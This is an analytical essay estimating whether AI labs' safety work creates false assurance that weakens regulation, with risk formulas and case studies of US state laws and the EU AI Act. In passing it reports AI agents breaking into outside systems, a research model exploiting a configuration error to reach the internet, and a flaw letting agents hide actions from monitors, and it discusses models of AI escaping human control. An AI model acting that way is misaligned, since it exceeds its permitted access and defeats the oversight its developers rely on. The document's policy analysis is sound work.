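Safety frameworks write risk compensation into company policy. Anthropic's original policy let the company move on to more dangerous models once it had completed a required safeguard. Anthropic used this logic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards.

The effect of such a release on risk depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of causing some serious harm, and its developer releases only models whose risk it estimates at below 1%. New safeguards reduce the chance to 2%, but the developer believes they reduce it to 0.9%, so it releases the model. The safeguards added 2 percentage points of risk if the developer would otherwise have kept the model in the laboratory, but removed 1 point if competition would have led it to release the model anyway. The launch announcement would look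 the same in both cases, and outsiders almost never learn which was true.

The pauses of August and September 2026 are clearer evidence because they followed a fall in confidence. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, both companies cut back. OpenAI took a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment, Axios reported on 18 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside hacking tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

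That stop lasted 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws and ways out to the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting systems down. It resumed training on 1 October, citing the repairs and evidence that no agent could trivially reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

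Outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published findings on 22 October from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. So training restarted on the company's own assurance, three weeks before the public heard about those weaknesses. OpenAI was right to restart if the repairs are good, but if it overrates them, the restart is an example of false assurance inside a lab.

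The pauses are evidence for the third premise of the false assurance argument as it applies to developers, which is that their managers act on the risk they perceive. The pauses also suggest that OpenAI's managers would have paused earlier if they had known how weak the containment was. But the managers' mistaken belief was about the company's own computer set-up, and there is no sign that published safety research caused it.

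Calculating η from the pauses requires assumptions that may not hold. Suppose the September news doubled the risk that OpenAI's managers saw in each unit of training, and that the 11 lost days, or 3% of a year, were their whole response. Then η is about 23. Also counting the August pause, as a complete stop of two weeks, lowers η to about 10. At these values, a lab that believed its risk had halved when it had fallen by only 10% would become 3% to 7% more active, and total risk would still fall.

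These figures are unreliable, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much its managers' beliefs changed. The model also leaves out one reason they had to stop, which is that some repairs are easier with the agents switched off. The break-ins may have raised D as well as k, because a company that has just apologised to its victims has more to lose from the next incident. Managers may also respond strongly to an alarming incident but hardly at all to a reassuring paper, or the reverse.

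Lower activity also does not always mean lower risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a lab that builds up safety knowledge while it develops stronger systems. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends more months exposed to the danger at that level, so delay reduces risk only if the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. A pause is more likely to help if safety research continues during it, and OpenAI spent its 11-day pause on security.

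### Choosing values

The table shows m/η, the share of a safety gain that a developer gives back. The figures in brackets are the part due to false assurance.

| | η = 2 | η = 5 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer judges the improvement correctly (m = 1) | 50% (0%) | 20% (0%) | 10% (0%) |
| Believes it twice as large (m = 2) | 100% (50%) | 40% (20%) | 20% (10%) |
| Believes it five times as large (m = 5) | 250% (200%) | 100% (80%) | 50% (40%) |

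A reasonable central guess is η = 5 and m = 2, which means that labs offset 40% of the gain by taking more risk, half of it because of false assurance. This η lies between the full compensation in Trammell's simplest case and the weak response suggested by the pauses. The value of m is a judgement. Lab managers know far more about their safeguards than legislators do, but Anthropic's staff underestimated how badly their models could behave, and OpenAI's missed several warnings. An η of 10 or higher would be reasonable for a lab that is racing as fast as it can, and 2 or lower for a lab that is holding back a powerful model because it fears a disaster. For the second lab, a twofold overestimate is enough to cancel the whole benefit.

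The effect on rivals needs a separate estimate, because a rival can be reassured by a lab's research without using it. Suppose Anthropic's publications lead a competitor to believe that its own risk per unit of activity is 5% lower, although the competitor has changed nothing. With η = 5, it becomes about 1% more active and its total risk rises by 1%. If its activity carried 200 basis points of catastrophic risk, that adds 2 basis points. A competitor that does adopt the methods gets a real reduction in risk per unit, which offsets at least part of the increase from its extra activity. The estimate therefore depends on both how much of the research rivals read and how much they put into practice.

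## Counting the cases where safety work raised concern or led to law

The reassurance deduction is negative when a lab's safety work led to more protective action than there would otherwise have been. An estimator who looks only for laws that reassurance prevented will miss these cases, so a fair search puts equal effort into both directions. Safety work can increase protection mainly through published findings of dangerous behaviour, which can alarm readers, and voluntary safety frameworks, which legislators can turn into binding rules.

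### Findings that alarmed officials

In June 2025 the New York State Senate passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, a bill to make the largest AI developers adopt safety plans. The sponsor's announcement, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2025), cited OpenAI's own finding that its latest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat and was close to being able to help novices. A lab's safety testing gave a legislator an argument for the bill. But the announcement also mentioned scams, surveillance in China and an international panel's warnings, and it came out after the vote, so it isn't evidence that the finding changed anyone's mind.

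Lab findings also reach officials second-hand. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) to inform their policies. It said several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, used companies' statements about biological risk and their discoveries of models being used in cyberattacks to argue for tougher rules. Searching legislators' speeches for "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" will miss this kind of influence.

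The break-ins of summer 2026 drew a more direct response. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 October, people from the labs and recently departed employees testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Investigations and hearings can lead to laws but do little to reduce risk by themselves, so an estimator should count them as a small rise in the chance of a law.

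Two government actions came too early to be attributed to OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the attack. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in late September that it was investigating the whole industry, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before the disclosure. Illinois enacted its AI safety law on 6 July, days before the attack.

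It also matters whether officials would have learned of the danger without the lab. Hugging Face had already disclosed that someone had attacked it when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Anthropic's disclosure added more, because the two victims it had reached hadn't noticed anything. If the company hadn't searched its own records, officials might never have heard of those incidents. But the labs' own testing caused the accidents that raised the alarm, so the estimate should count the decision to search and publish as a benefit and any damage from the accidents as a harm.

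### California

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers had already established safety frameworks "as an industry best practice". It found that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. The legislature thus used the labs' voluntary work as a model and acted because of the gaps in it.

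The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and secure model weights. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, which they can do in a system card. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and report critical incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

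The leading labs already did much of this, so most of the added protection comes from covering less careful companies and making broken promises punishable. But a company can rewrite its promises at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause under that rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company could legally publish a framework saying it does essentially nothing about these risks, and that the law doesn't require a developer that discovers a catastrophic risk to reduce it.

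SB 53 also allows some false assurance. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's July account of its models' break-ins, which the company largely withdrew in September, would probably fall under that exception. The reports companies send the state about incidents and internal use are exempt from public records requests, so they may alarm officials but not voters.

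An earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required an independent audit every year from 2030 and let the attorney general update the definition of the models it covered. Both provisions were removed before Newsom signed the bill.

### New York

New York already had a stronger bill when California's became law. An early print of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It required annual independent audits and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Assembly member Alex Bores, its other sponsor, nevertheless presented it as a modest step. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, he said of companies' voluntary safety commitments that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law".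 He had earlier said that the bill largely replicated promises made to the Biden administration and at the 2024 Seoul summit, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a rewrite that was almost word for word SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators negotiated some improvements. Companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours, describe their safety measures in detail and answer to a new state office, which can write further rules. But the bill lost its ban on unsafe releases. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that the final version dropped protections for employees who report dangers and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Cooley lists the audit among the losses, but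 MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says an earlier amendment removed it, in which case California's law may not have been the cause.

The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost exactly. California had turned companies' voluntary practice into law, and New York then replaced a stronger bill of its own with text from that law. Anyone who credits the frameworks with inspiring two laws has to subtract what the original New York bill would have achieved, multiplied by its chance of surviving.

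New York's early print treated the critical failure of a technical control, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, as a reportable incident if it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The break-ins of summer 2026 would probably have qualified. New York replaced this definition with California's, which mainly covers deaths, injuries, enormous losses and models that deceive their developers to escape control. The break-ins injured nobody and fit that definition poorly, so the labs could arguably have kept quiet about them under it. What officials learned that summer may have depended on labs choosing to disclose it, even though California had a reporting law in force.

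City & State attributes the earlier weakening of SB 53 to pressure from wealthy AI developers. In New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the RAISE Act's sponsors said that technology companies and investors had spent millions trying to kill or weaken their bill. Such lobbying can succeed without reassuring anyone that AI is safe. Hochul's stated objection, in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", which is unrelated to whether labs have the risk under control.

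### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. Unlike those laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin only in January 2028.

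The auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish this kind of review from an assessment of whether the framework is adequate for the risk. A company could pass a compliance review with an inadequate framework, and even the best framework in Stelling and colleagues' study earned only about a third of the marks. Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, partly because reviewers find lapses that the company overlooked. They also warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security. Audits began partly as a voluntary practice, since Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already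 committed to outside compliance reviews.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a company can show that it meets them by signing the voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must write a safety framework, report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The last condition resembles the release ban that New York dropped, but each company largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company can decline to sign and demonstrate compliance another way, but the Code still makes the labs' method close to compulsory.

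### Officials who preferred to wait

Opponents of regulation have also used the false assurance argument. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophe and created a state board to oversee them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill might give people "a false sense of security" about how well the state controlled AI, because it covered only the most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

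Newsom's argument has the same structure as the critics' argument against the labs, with a law in place of the safety work. It likewise assumes that the public would overrate the law and, as a result, skip some protective action, such as demanding rules for small models. Newsom offered no evidence for either assumption. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models and puts its main duties on companies with high revenue. If a narrow scope would have misled the public in 2024, it should have done so in 2025. Perhaps he thought candour about the law's limits would prevent this, since he said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Or perhaps his real objection was to the stricter duties in SB 1047.

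Newsom's veto message did give reasons to wait, but it based them on guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing and on risk analyses by his own agencies, not on the labs' safety work. An estimator should record the veto as a case of safety work cited for delay, and count none of it against Anthropic or OpenAI.

European officials came closer to offering self-regulation as a substitute for law. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models (large models that companies adapt to many uses) follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The proposal failed, and the final Act included binding duties for these developers.

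The United States took the voluntary route, at least for a time. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce it, and Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported.

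The dates make it harder to count the Accord as a case of voluntary safety work replacing a law. Trump had already rejected guardrails for AI by mid-September, saying that the only one needed was a strong and smart president, so the Accord can't have caused his opposition, though it may have given him something to show people who wanted action. If it did harm, it did so by satisfying members of Congress who would otherwise have pushed for a law. Evidence for that would be a member who had backed a binding bill and then cited the Accord as a reason to hold off. The Accord could also help a later bill, as the voluntary frameworks helped SB 53, because signatories that already have an external auditor will find it hard to call a compulsory one unworkable. One signatory, OpenAI, had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, so not all the companies were presenting self-regulation as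 enough.

### Coding official statements

Because a critic can quote the Accord and a supporter can quote SB 53, an estimator should avoid selective picking by choosing the documents before reading them, for example every veto message, signing statement, committee analysis and sponsor's announcement on frontier AI bills in a given period. The estimator then assigns one or more of three codes to each statement that mentions a lab's safety work.

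- *Reason to act*: the speaker uses a lab's finding, warning or failure to argue for protective action.
- *Reason to wait*: the speaker argues that existing safety work makes a measure unnecessary or premature.
- *Model*: the speaker takes the content of a rule from what labs already do.

The coder also records whether the decision was still open when the official spoke, whether the audience could have learned the same thing elsewhere, which lab's work was involved, and what changed in the text of the measure. A second person should code the same documents independently, because whether a speaker cited the work as a model or as a reason to wait often depends on what the speaker was arguing against.

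| Case | Code | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| New York sponsor cites OpenAI's biological finding, June 2025 | Reason to act | The Senate had already voted |
| California legislature's finding on voluntary frameworks, 2025 | Model and reason to act | Earlier drafts contained stronger duties |
| Bores presents RAISE as existing commitments in legal form, 2025 | Model | He may have stressed this to make the bill seem modest |
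| Hochul substitutes California's text, December 2025 | Model | It replaced a stronger bill, and she cited specificity |
| Newsom's veto, September 2024 | Reason to wait | He cited government work, not a lab's |
| Hawley investigates OpenAI, September 2026 | Reason to act | Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Model, possibly reason to wait | Trump had already rejected guardrails |

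"Model" is the most common code in this small sample, and the only clear "reason to wait" has nothing to do with a lab. This is weak evidence against a large deduction for reassured officials. But the sample consists of prominent cases, and even a good sample would contain only the reasons officials give in public, some of which are excuses. An estimator also can't add up the codes as if they were equal, because one sentence that helps to remove a release ban may matter more than ten speeches that cite a system card.

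### The laws that did not pass

By July 2026 three American states had laws on catastrophic AI risk. The number of such laws could rise while protection fell, so each one is not necessarily evidence against the false assurance argument. Suppose that without voluntary frameworks a state has a 20% chance of passing a strong law that cuts catastrophic risk by 50 basis points, and otherwise passes nothing. The expected reduction is 10 basis points. Now suppose that with the frameworks as a model, the chance of the strong law falls to 10%, but there is a 60% chance of a weak law that cuts risk by 5 basis points. The chance of having a law rises from 20% to 70%, yet the expected reduction falls to 8 basis points. If the weak law cuts risk by 10 basis points, the expected reduction rises to 11 and the frameworks have helped.

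These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the two things an estimator needs to know: how much the weak law is worth compared with the strong one, and how much the model reduced the strong one's chances. Successive drafts are the best available evidence on the second, because they show which provisions disappeared and when. In New York, the release ban survived until Governor Hochul proposed California's text. That timing suggests SB 53 contributed to the ban's removal, but Hochul disliked the original bill and might have vetoed it or demanded a different rewrite without SB 53. California's text saved a law if a veto was the likely alternative, but it led to a weaker law if she would otherwise have signed something closer to the original.

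### Whether weak standards stay

Critics of these laws reply that a weak standard is hard to change once it is written into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries most about a federal copy of SB 53. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend a law when the technology changes, whereas Congress can take years even when its members agree. The group wants any federal law to let an agency set minimum standards and update them. A federal law could also override stronger state laws, and Cooley reports that the White House has urged Congress to do that. Bengio and colleagues describe a general dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting can leave people exposed.

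The evidence from the first year is mixed. New York shortened the reporting deadline and gave a regulator power to write rules, and Illinois added audits less than ten months after SB 53 became law. Some in the industry had claimed that SB 53 was the ceiling, and Bores said the New York deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling". But these improvements concern reporting and checking, and each company still writes its own framework, which is the core of the California model. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will operate in those states anyway. Companies that have built compliance around that standard will have a reason to defend it.

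A weak law can reduce protection by becoming the standard, even if nobody believes anything false. Newsom has said that SB 53 doesn't do enough, and a legislator may copy it knowing that it is weak, because a bill is easier to pass if it has already passed elsewhere. An estimator should subtract that loss from the benefit of the frameworks as a model for legislation, and keep the reassurance deduction for officials who wrongly thought the weak law was enough.

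## Calculating the deduction for one lab

The net benefit of a lab's safety work, in basis points of catastrophe probability, is

net benefit = B − Σ(s × d × v) + alarm credit

B is the direct benefit. The other letters describe one protective action, such as a particular bill. The letter d is how much all labs' safety work together lowers the chance of that action, s is the share of that drop for which one lab is responsible, and v is the amount of risk the action would have removed. Σ means that the estimator calculates s × d × v for each action and adds the results. The alarm credit has the same form but covers actions that safety work made more likely.

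Suppose the labs' publications lower a bill's chance of passing from 30% to 27%, so d is 0.03. If the bill would have removed 100 basis points of risk and one lab is responsible for 30% of the fall, that lab's deduction is 0.3 × 0.03 × 100 = 0.9 basis points.

The estimator has to name the action before choosing any numbers, because the same safety work can help one bill and hinder another. If the audience does something else, v is only the difference in value between the two actions.

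### The whole response or the unwarranted part

Some of the lost protection results from reasonable judgements. Suppose well-informed legislators would have made the bill 1 point less likely to pass, because the labs' safeguards leave the law less to achieve, but the actual legislators make it 3 points less likely. False assurance accounts for the other 2 points. An estimate of the lab's net effect should still use all 3, since the law would have lowered the chance of a catastrophe regardless of why legislators dropped it. Only the part due to false assurance, 0.6 of the 0.9 basis points, should be used to estimate how much protection a lab could recover by correcting what people believe.

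Dana and Nadler cite economic theory that voluntary action can benefit society even when it crowds out regulation, because self-regulation has lower transaction costs. This holds only if the firms' efforts are genuine, and society may still gain less than it would have from regulation. Lower transaction costs belong in a full cost-benefit analysis but not in this formula, because they don't reduce the probability of a catastrophe.

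Real safeguards affect v and B. Let q be the chance that the law would pass without the lab's work, and let o be the overlap, the risk that either the law or the lab's work could remove. Ignoring other labs, if the lab does nothing, the law removes v + o with probability q. If the lab does the work, it removes B, and the law removes a further v with probability q − d. The expected net benefit of the lab's work is therefore B − d × v − q × o.

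So v should be the risk that the law would remove with the lab's safeguards already in place. The last term accounts for the chance that a law would have forced the lab to do some of the same things anyway. With a 30% chance of a law and an overlap of 10 basis points, this term is 3 basis points, more than three times the deduction in the example. It doesn't depend on anybody's confidence, so an estimator should subtract it from B at the start.

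### Cheaper ways to buy goodwill

The value of s depends partly on how a lab would have reassured people without the work in question. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum post by someone about to join a frontier lab's safety team, listed safetywashing among the drawbacks. A commenter thought this mattered little for research on extreme risks. Those risks seem weird to anyone who doesn't already take them seriously, so companies have far cheaper ways to win goodwill from the audiences that matter. The commenter thought people working on everyday safety, or on sharing the benefits of AI, should worry more.

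If that is right, a lab could end its research on extreme risks, spend a fraction of the money on more popular causes and reassure people just as well. The research would then be responsible for very little of the reassurance. If s were 0.03 instead of 0.3, every deduction would be a tenth as large.

Another commenter replied that such research may be weird, but it impresses some of the people who matter. Readers of LessWrong and related forums have some influence, and many are good machine-learning researchers whom the labs would like to hire. A lab can therefore gain from appearing to care about extreme risks.

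Both commenters could be right about different audiences. Most voters will never hear of a paper on deceptive models, so s for that paper is probably close to zero among them. Among safety-minded recruits and donors it could be well above one-half, because a popular cause would not persuade them to join or fund a lab. Legislators working on catastrophic risk are probably closer to the recruits than to the voters. California's legislature cited the developers' safety frameworks in its findings, and a charitable programme would have given it nothing to cite.

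The commenters also disagreed about how much weight to give publicity of this kind. One ranked it among the most important reasons not to work at a lab. Another pointed out that the same kind of safety research has this drawback outside the labs too. A researcher who moves to an independent organisation but keeps the same agenda may therefore provide about as much reassurance as before.

### Dividing the effect among several labs

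Each lab's share depends on how reassurance builds up as more labs take part. Malhotra and colleagues found that reassurance jumps when the last firms join. On their figures, if one of six equal labs dropped its safety framework, support for a law would recover 7 of the 13 points it had lost, so that lab's *marginal share* is 54%. But the same calculation applies to each of the other five labs, so the six marginal effects add up to 42 points, although support fell by only 13.

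Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes the same problem with two donors, Alice and Bob, whose gifts together produce 15 units of benefit. The benefit disappears if either withdraws, so each has a counterfactual impact of 15, and their separate impacts add up to 30. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the total without counting any of it twice. Each participant's share is the average change in the total when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Alice and Bob get 7.5 each. An introductory example on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Shapley values*, applies the method to a three-player card team, whose members' shares add up to the 300 points in their combined hand.

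Dividing the 13-point fall among six equal labs gives each about 2.2 points, an *average share* of 17%. The share of 0.3 in the example lies between this average share and the marginal share of 54%.

The right share depends on the question. If the other labs will keep their frameworks regardless, a lab deciding whether to publish its own should use the marginal share. Someone scoring all the labs for comparison should use the Shapley value, so that the scores add up to the total. B should be calculated on the same basis as the share, because research that a rival would have published a month later has a small marginal benefit. For a question about the whole industry's safety work, s is 1 and B is the industry's total benefit.

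Sempere gives a reason to be careful with marginal figures. If Alice and Bob gave to different causes, they would produce 20 units of good in total, and each would be responsible for 10. A donor who wanted the largest counterfactual impact would instead choose the option with an impact of 15, so together they would produce less good. Labs could make a similar mistake. All six might drop their frameworks, each reasoning that this would restore 7 points of support for regulation. They would then lose the benefit of six frameworks and recover 13 points, not 42.

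A lab that others imitate has a larger marginal share. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks only because Anthropic did, then without Anthropic three of the six frameworks would not exist and support would have fallen by only about 1 point. Anthropic would be responsible for 12 of the 13 points, or 92%, but it could also claim the direct benefit of the two frameworks it prompted.

These shares are ratios, so they would not change if the whole effect were much smaller, as Kim, Macey and Underhill's later experiment suggests it is. But they depend on most of the fall coming when the last few firms join, and the evidence for that comes from a single set of experiments on environmental rules.

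### How much risk the action would have removed

Estimates of v vary far more than estimates of s. California's transparency law may be worth a few basis points, whereas *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a rule that would be worth more than a thousand. In Gan's model, a regulator decides how one AI lab must divide its computing power. At full speed, the lab puts 50% into making its models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Over 18 months, it progresses from a model that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control.

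The danger in each month, called the hazard, grows as the models become more capable. Part of it accrues with time, because a model in use has repeated chances to escape control, and the rest accrues with each gain in capability, regardless of how quickly the lab makes it. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies all later hazard by e^(−S), so knowledge gained earlier protects more of the period.

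The regulator may reduce the services customers receive during the 18 months by at most 11.5%, or about two months' worth. If it spreads the extra safety computing evenly, the safety share rises from 5% to 14.8%, and a 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 58%. If it puts the extra safety work first, the safety share starts above one-third and returns to 5% by the midpoint of capability development, and the 75% chance falls to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, putting the extra safety work first lowers it to 14%.

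That second reduction is 11 percentage points, so v is 1,100 basis points. The table uses Gan's results for four starting probabilities. The last two columns show, for a lab with s = 0.3, the deduction when d is 10 points and the value of d at which the deduction would cancel a direct benefit of 20 basis points.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance with front-loaded safety work | v (basis points) | Deduction (basis points) | d that cancels B = 20 |
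|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | 2,400 | 72 | 3 points |
| 25% | 14% | 1,100 | 33 | 6 points |
| 10% | 5.3% | 470 | 14 | 14 points |
| 5% | 2.6% | 240 | 7 | 28 points |

In every row the rule cuts the total hazard by nearly half, so v depends mostly on how dangerous the estimator thought AI was to begin with. But an estimator who expects less danger should usually expect a smaller B too. If B is always 0.8% of the starting risk, which is 20 basis points in the 25% row, the break-even d stays between about 6 and 8 points in all four rows.

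Gan says that his inputs are judgements, "not estimates". He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and he acknowledges that this choice makes the research productive. He models one lab and represents its rivals only by a 12-month limit on delay. He assumes that the supply of computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the regulator does, and that the regulator can see how the lab uses it. He compared a limited set of rules and did not test this kind of rule against others, such as a ceiling on risk.

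The assumption that the danger ends after 18 months can change v more than any of these. In a version Gan tested where the danger continues, a rule with a constant safety share leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99.25%. The rule can therefore have lowered that chance by at most 75 basis points, compared with about 1,700 for the same kind of rule in the main version.

An action can even have a negative v. Gan proves that if safety research teaches nothing, moving computing power to it from capability research raises the risk, because the lab spends longer at each dangerous level. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong post on a proposed international slowdown, discusses the worry that the deal could break down. The race afterward might be faster and more dangerous than if the countries had never made a deal, and could turn a 10% risk of extinction into a much larger one. The reply is that speed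 may not be a major cause of the danger, and that knowledge of how to align AI systems will also matter. False assurance from labs' safety work would be useful if it prevented a deal that would have collapsed in this way.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives an even wider range for the benefit of political effort. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% under his most ambitious plan, which involves strong international cooperation, and about 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort. The difference is 6,800 basis points, but it reflects one person's judgements about whole scenarios, and no single bill would move the world from one to the other.

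An estimator who takes v from Gan's model should check B against the same model. In that model, half of the normal learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power. If the lab devoted no computing power to safety and nothing else changed, the modeled chance of catastrophe would rise from 25% to roughly 43%. Ordinary safety research is therefore worth about 1,800 basis points in the model, and a lab responsible for a tenth of that would have a B of 180. The 5% share is also plausible, since Gan reports that Anthropic estimated about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026.

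Combining v = 1,100 with B = 20 therefore assumes that safety research works very well when a law requires it and hardly at all when a lab does it voluntarily. That could be true if the voluntary research is mostly poor or duplicates what others do. Remmelt Ellen's position avoids this problem because Ellen expects safety research to fail and restrictions on scaling to succeed. But someone who agrees with Ellen needs a value of v for restrictions, which can't be calculated from a model in which the protection comes from safety research.

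### Two cases and their break-even points

The following two cases are illustrative and apply to a single lab. In both, the direct benefit is 20 basis points and s is 0.3.

| | Modest case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the law's chance, d | 3 points | 10 points |
| Risk the law would have removed, v | 100 basis points | 1,100 basis points |
| Deduction, s × d × v | 0.9 | 33 |
| Net benefit | 19.1 | −13 |
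| Break-even d | 67 points | 6 points |

The deduction equals B when d = B/(s × v). In the modest case, this break-even d is 20/(0.3 × 100), or about 67 percentage points, so safety work would have to turn a law likely to pass into one almost certain to fail before the deduction equaled B. In the severe case, it is 20/(0.3 × 1,100), or about 6 percentage points.

The public-opinion experiments support a d of roughly 0.4 to 5 points for an industry-wide programme, depending on how strongly a law's chances respond to lost support. In the severe case, the net effect would be negative only if officials and activists also lost interest in the law. If d is 0.4 points, the deduction in the severe case is 1.3 basis points, and the lab keeps almost all of its credit.

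The value of d also can't exceed the law's chance of passing without the labs' safety work, so a fall of 10 points is possible only if that chance was at least 10%. That is doubtful for a rule as strict as Gan's, and he points out that even the White House Accord of September 2026 sets no amount of computing power for safety research. If such a rule never had more than a 2% chance, the largest possible deduction is 0.3 × 0.02 × 1,100, or 6.6 basis points. An estimator defending the severe case should explain how the law would have passed.

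In the severe case, the lab does net harm if s is above 0.18. With the average share of 0.17, it has a net benefit of about 2 basis points. With the marginal share of 0.54, the deduction is 59 basis points and the lab does 39 basis points of net harm. Two people who agree about the law and its chances could therefore still disagree about whether the lab's safety work did net good, because they use different values of s.

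### Adding the alarm credit

Safety work can also make a law more likely. For example, the sponsor of New York's bill cited OpenAI's findings about biological threats. Suppose all labs' alarming findings together raise the chance of a law worth 100 basis points by 5 percentage points, and s is again 0.3. The alarm credit is 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.5 basis points. This raises the net benefit in the modest case from 19.1 to 20.6 basis points, slightly more than the direct benefit.

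In the severe case, the same credit only raises the result from −13 to −11.5. This assumes that the alarming findings raised the chance of a weaker law than the one that reassurance prevented. If they made the strict law 5 percentage points more likely, the credit would be 0.3 × 0.05 × 1,100 = 16.5 and the net benefit would be 3.5. The estimator therefore has to decide which law each finding made more likely. Alarming findings have often led to reporting rules, which are probably worth much less than the strictest proposals.

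A lab's share of the alarm can differ from its share of the reassurance, because one lab can alarm people by publishing a single frightening result, whatever the other labs do. A lab that publishes most of the frightening results might have an alarm share, s, of 0.8, which would raise the credit in the modest case to 4 basis points.

### Counting the same loss twice

Estimates of a lab's overall effect often count lobbying separately. Malhotra and colleagues present voluntary self-regulation as another way for business to influence policy, so the same lost law may be counted under both lobbying and false assurance.

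Suppose lobbying alone would make a law 10 points less likely to pass and safety work alone would make it 3 points less likely, but together they make it only 11 points less likely because they persuade some of the same people. Entering 10 and 3 separately would overstate the loss by 2 points. The Shapley method can divide the 11 points between the two causes, just as it can divide credit between labs. Safety work adds 3 points if counted first and 1 if counted after lobbying, so it gets the average, 2, and lobbying gets the other 9.

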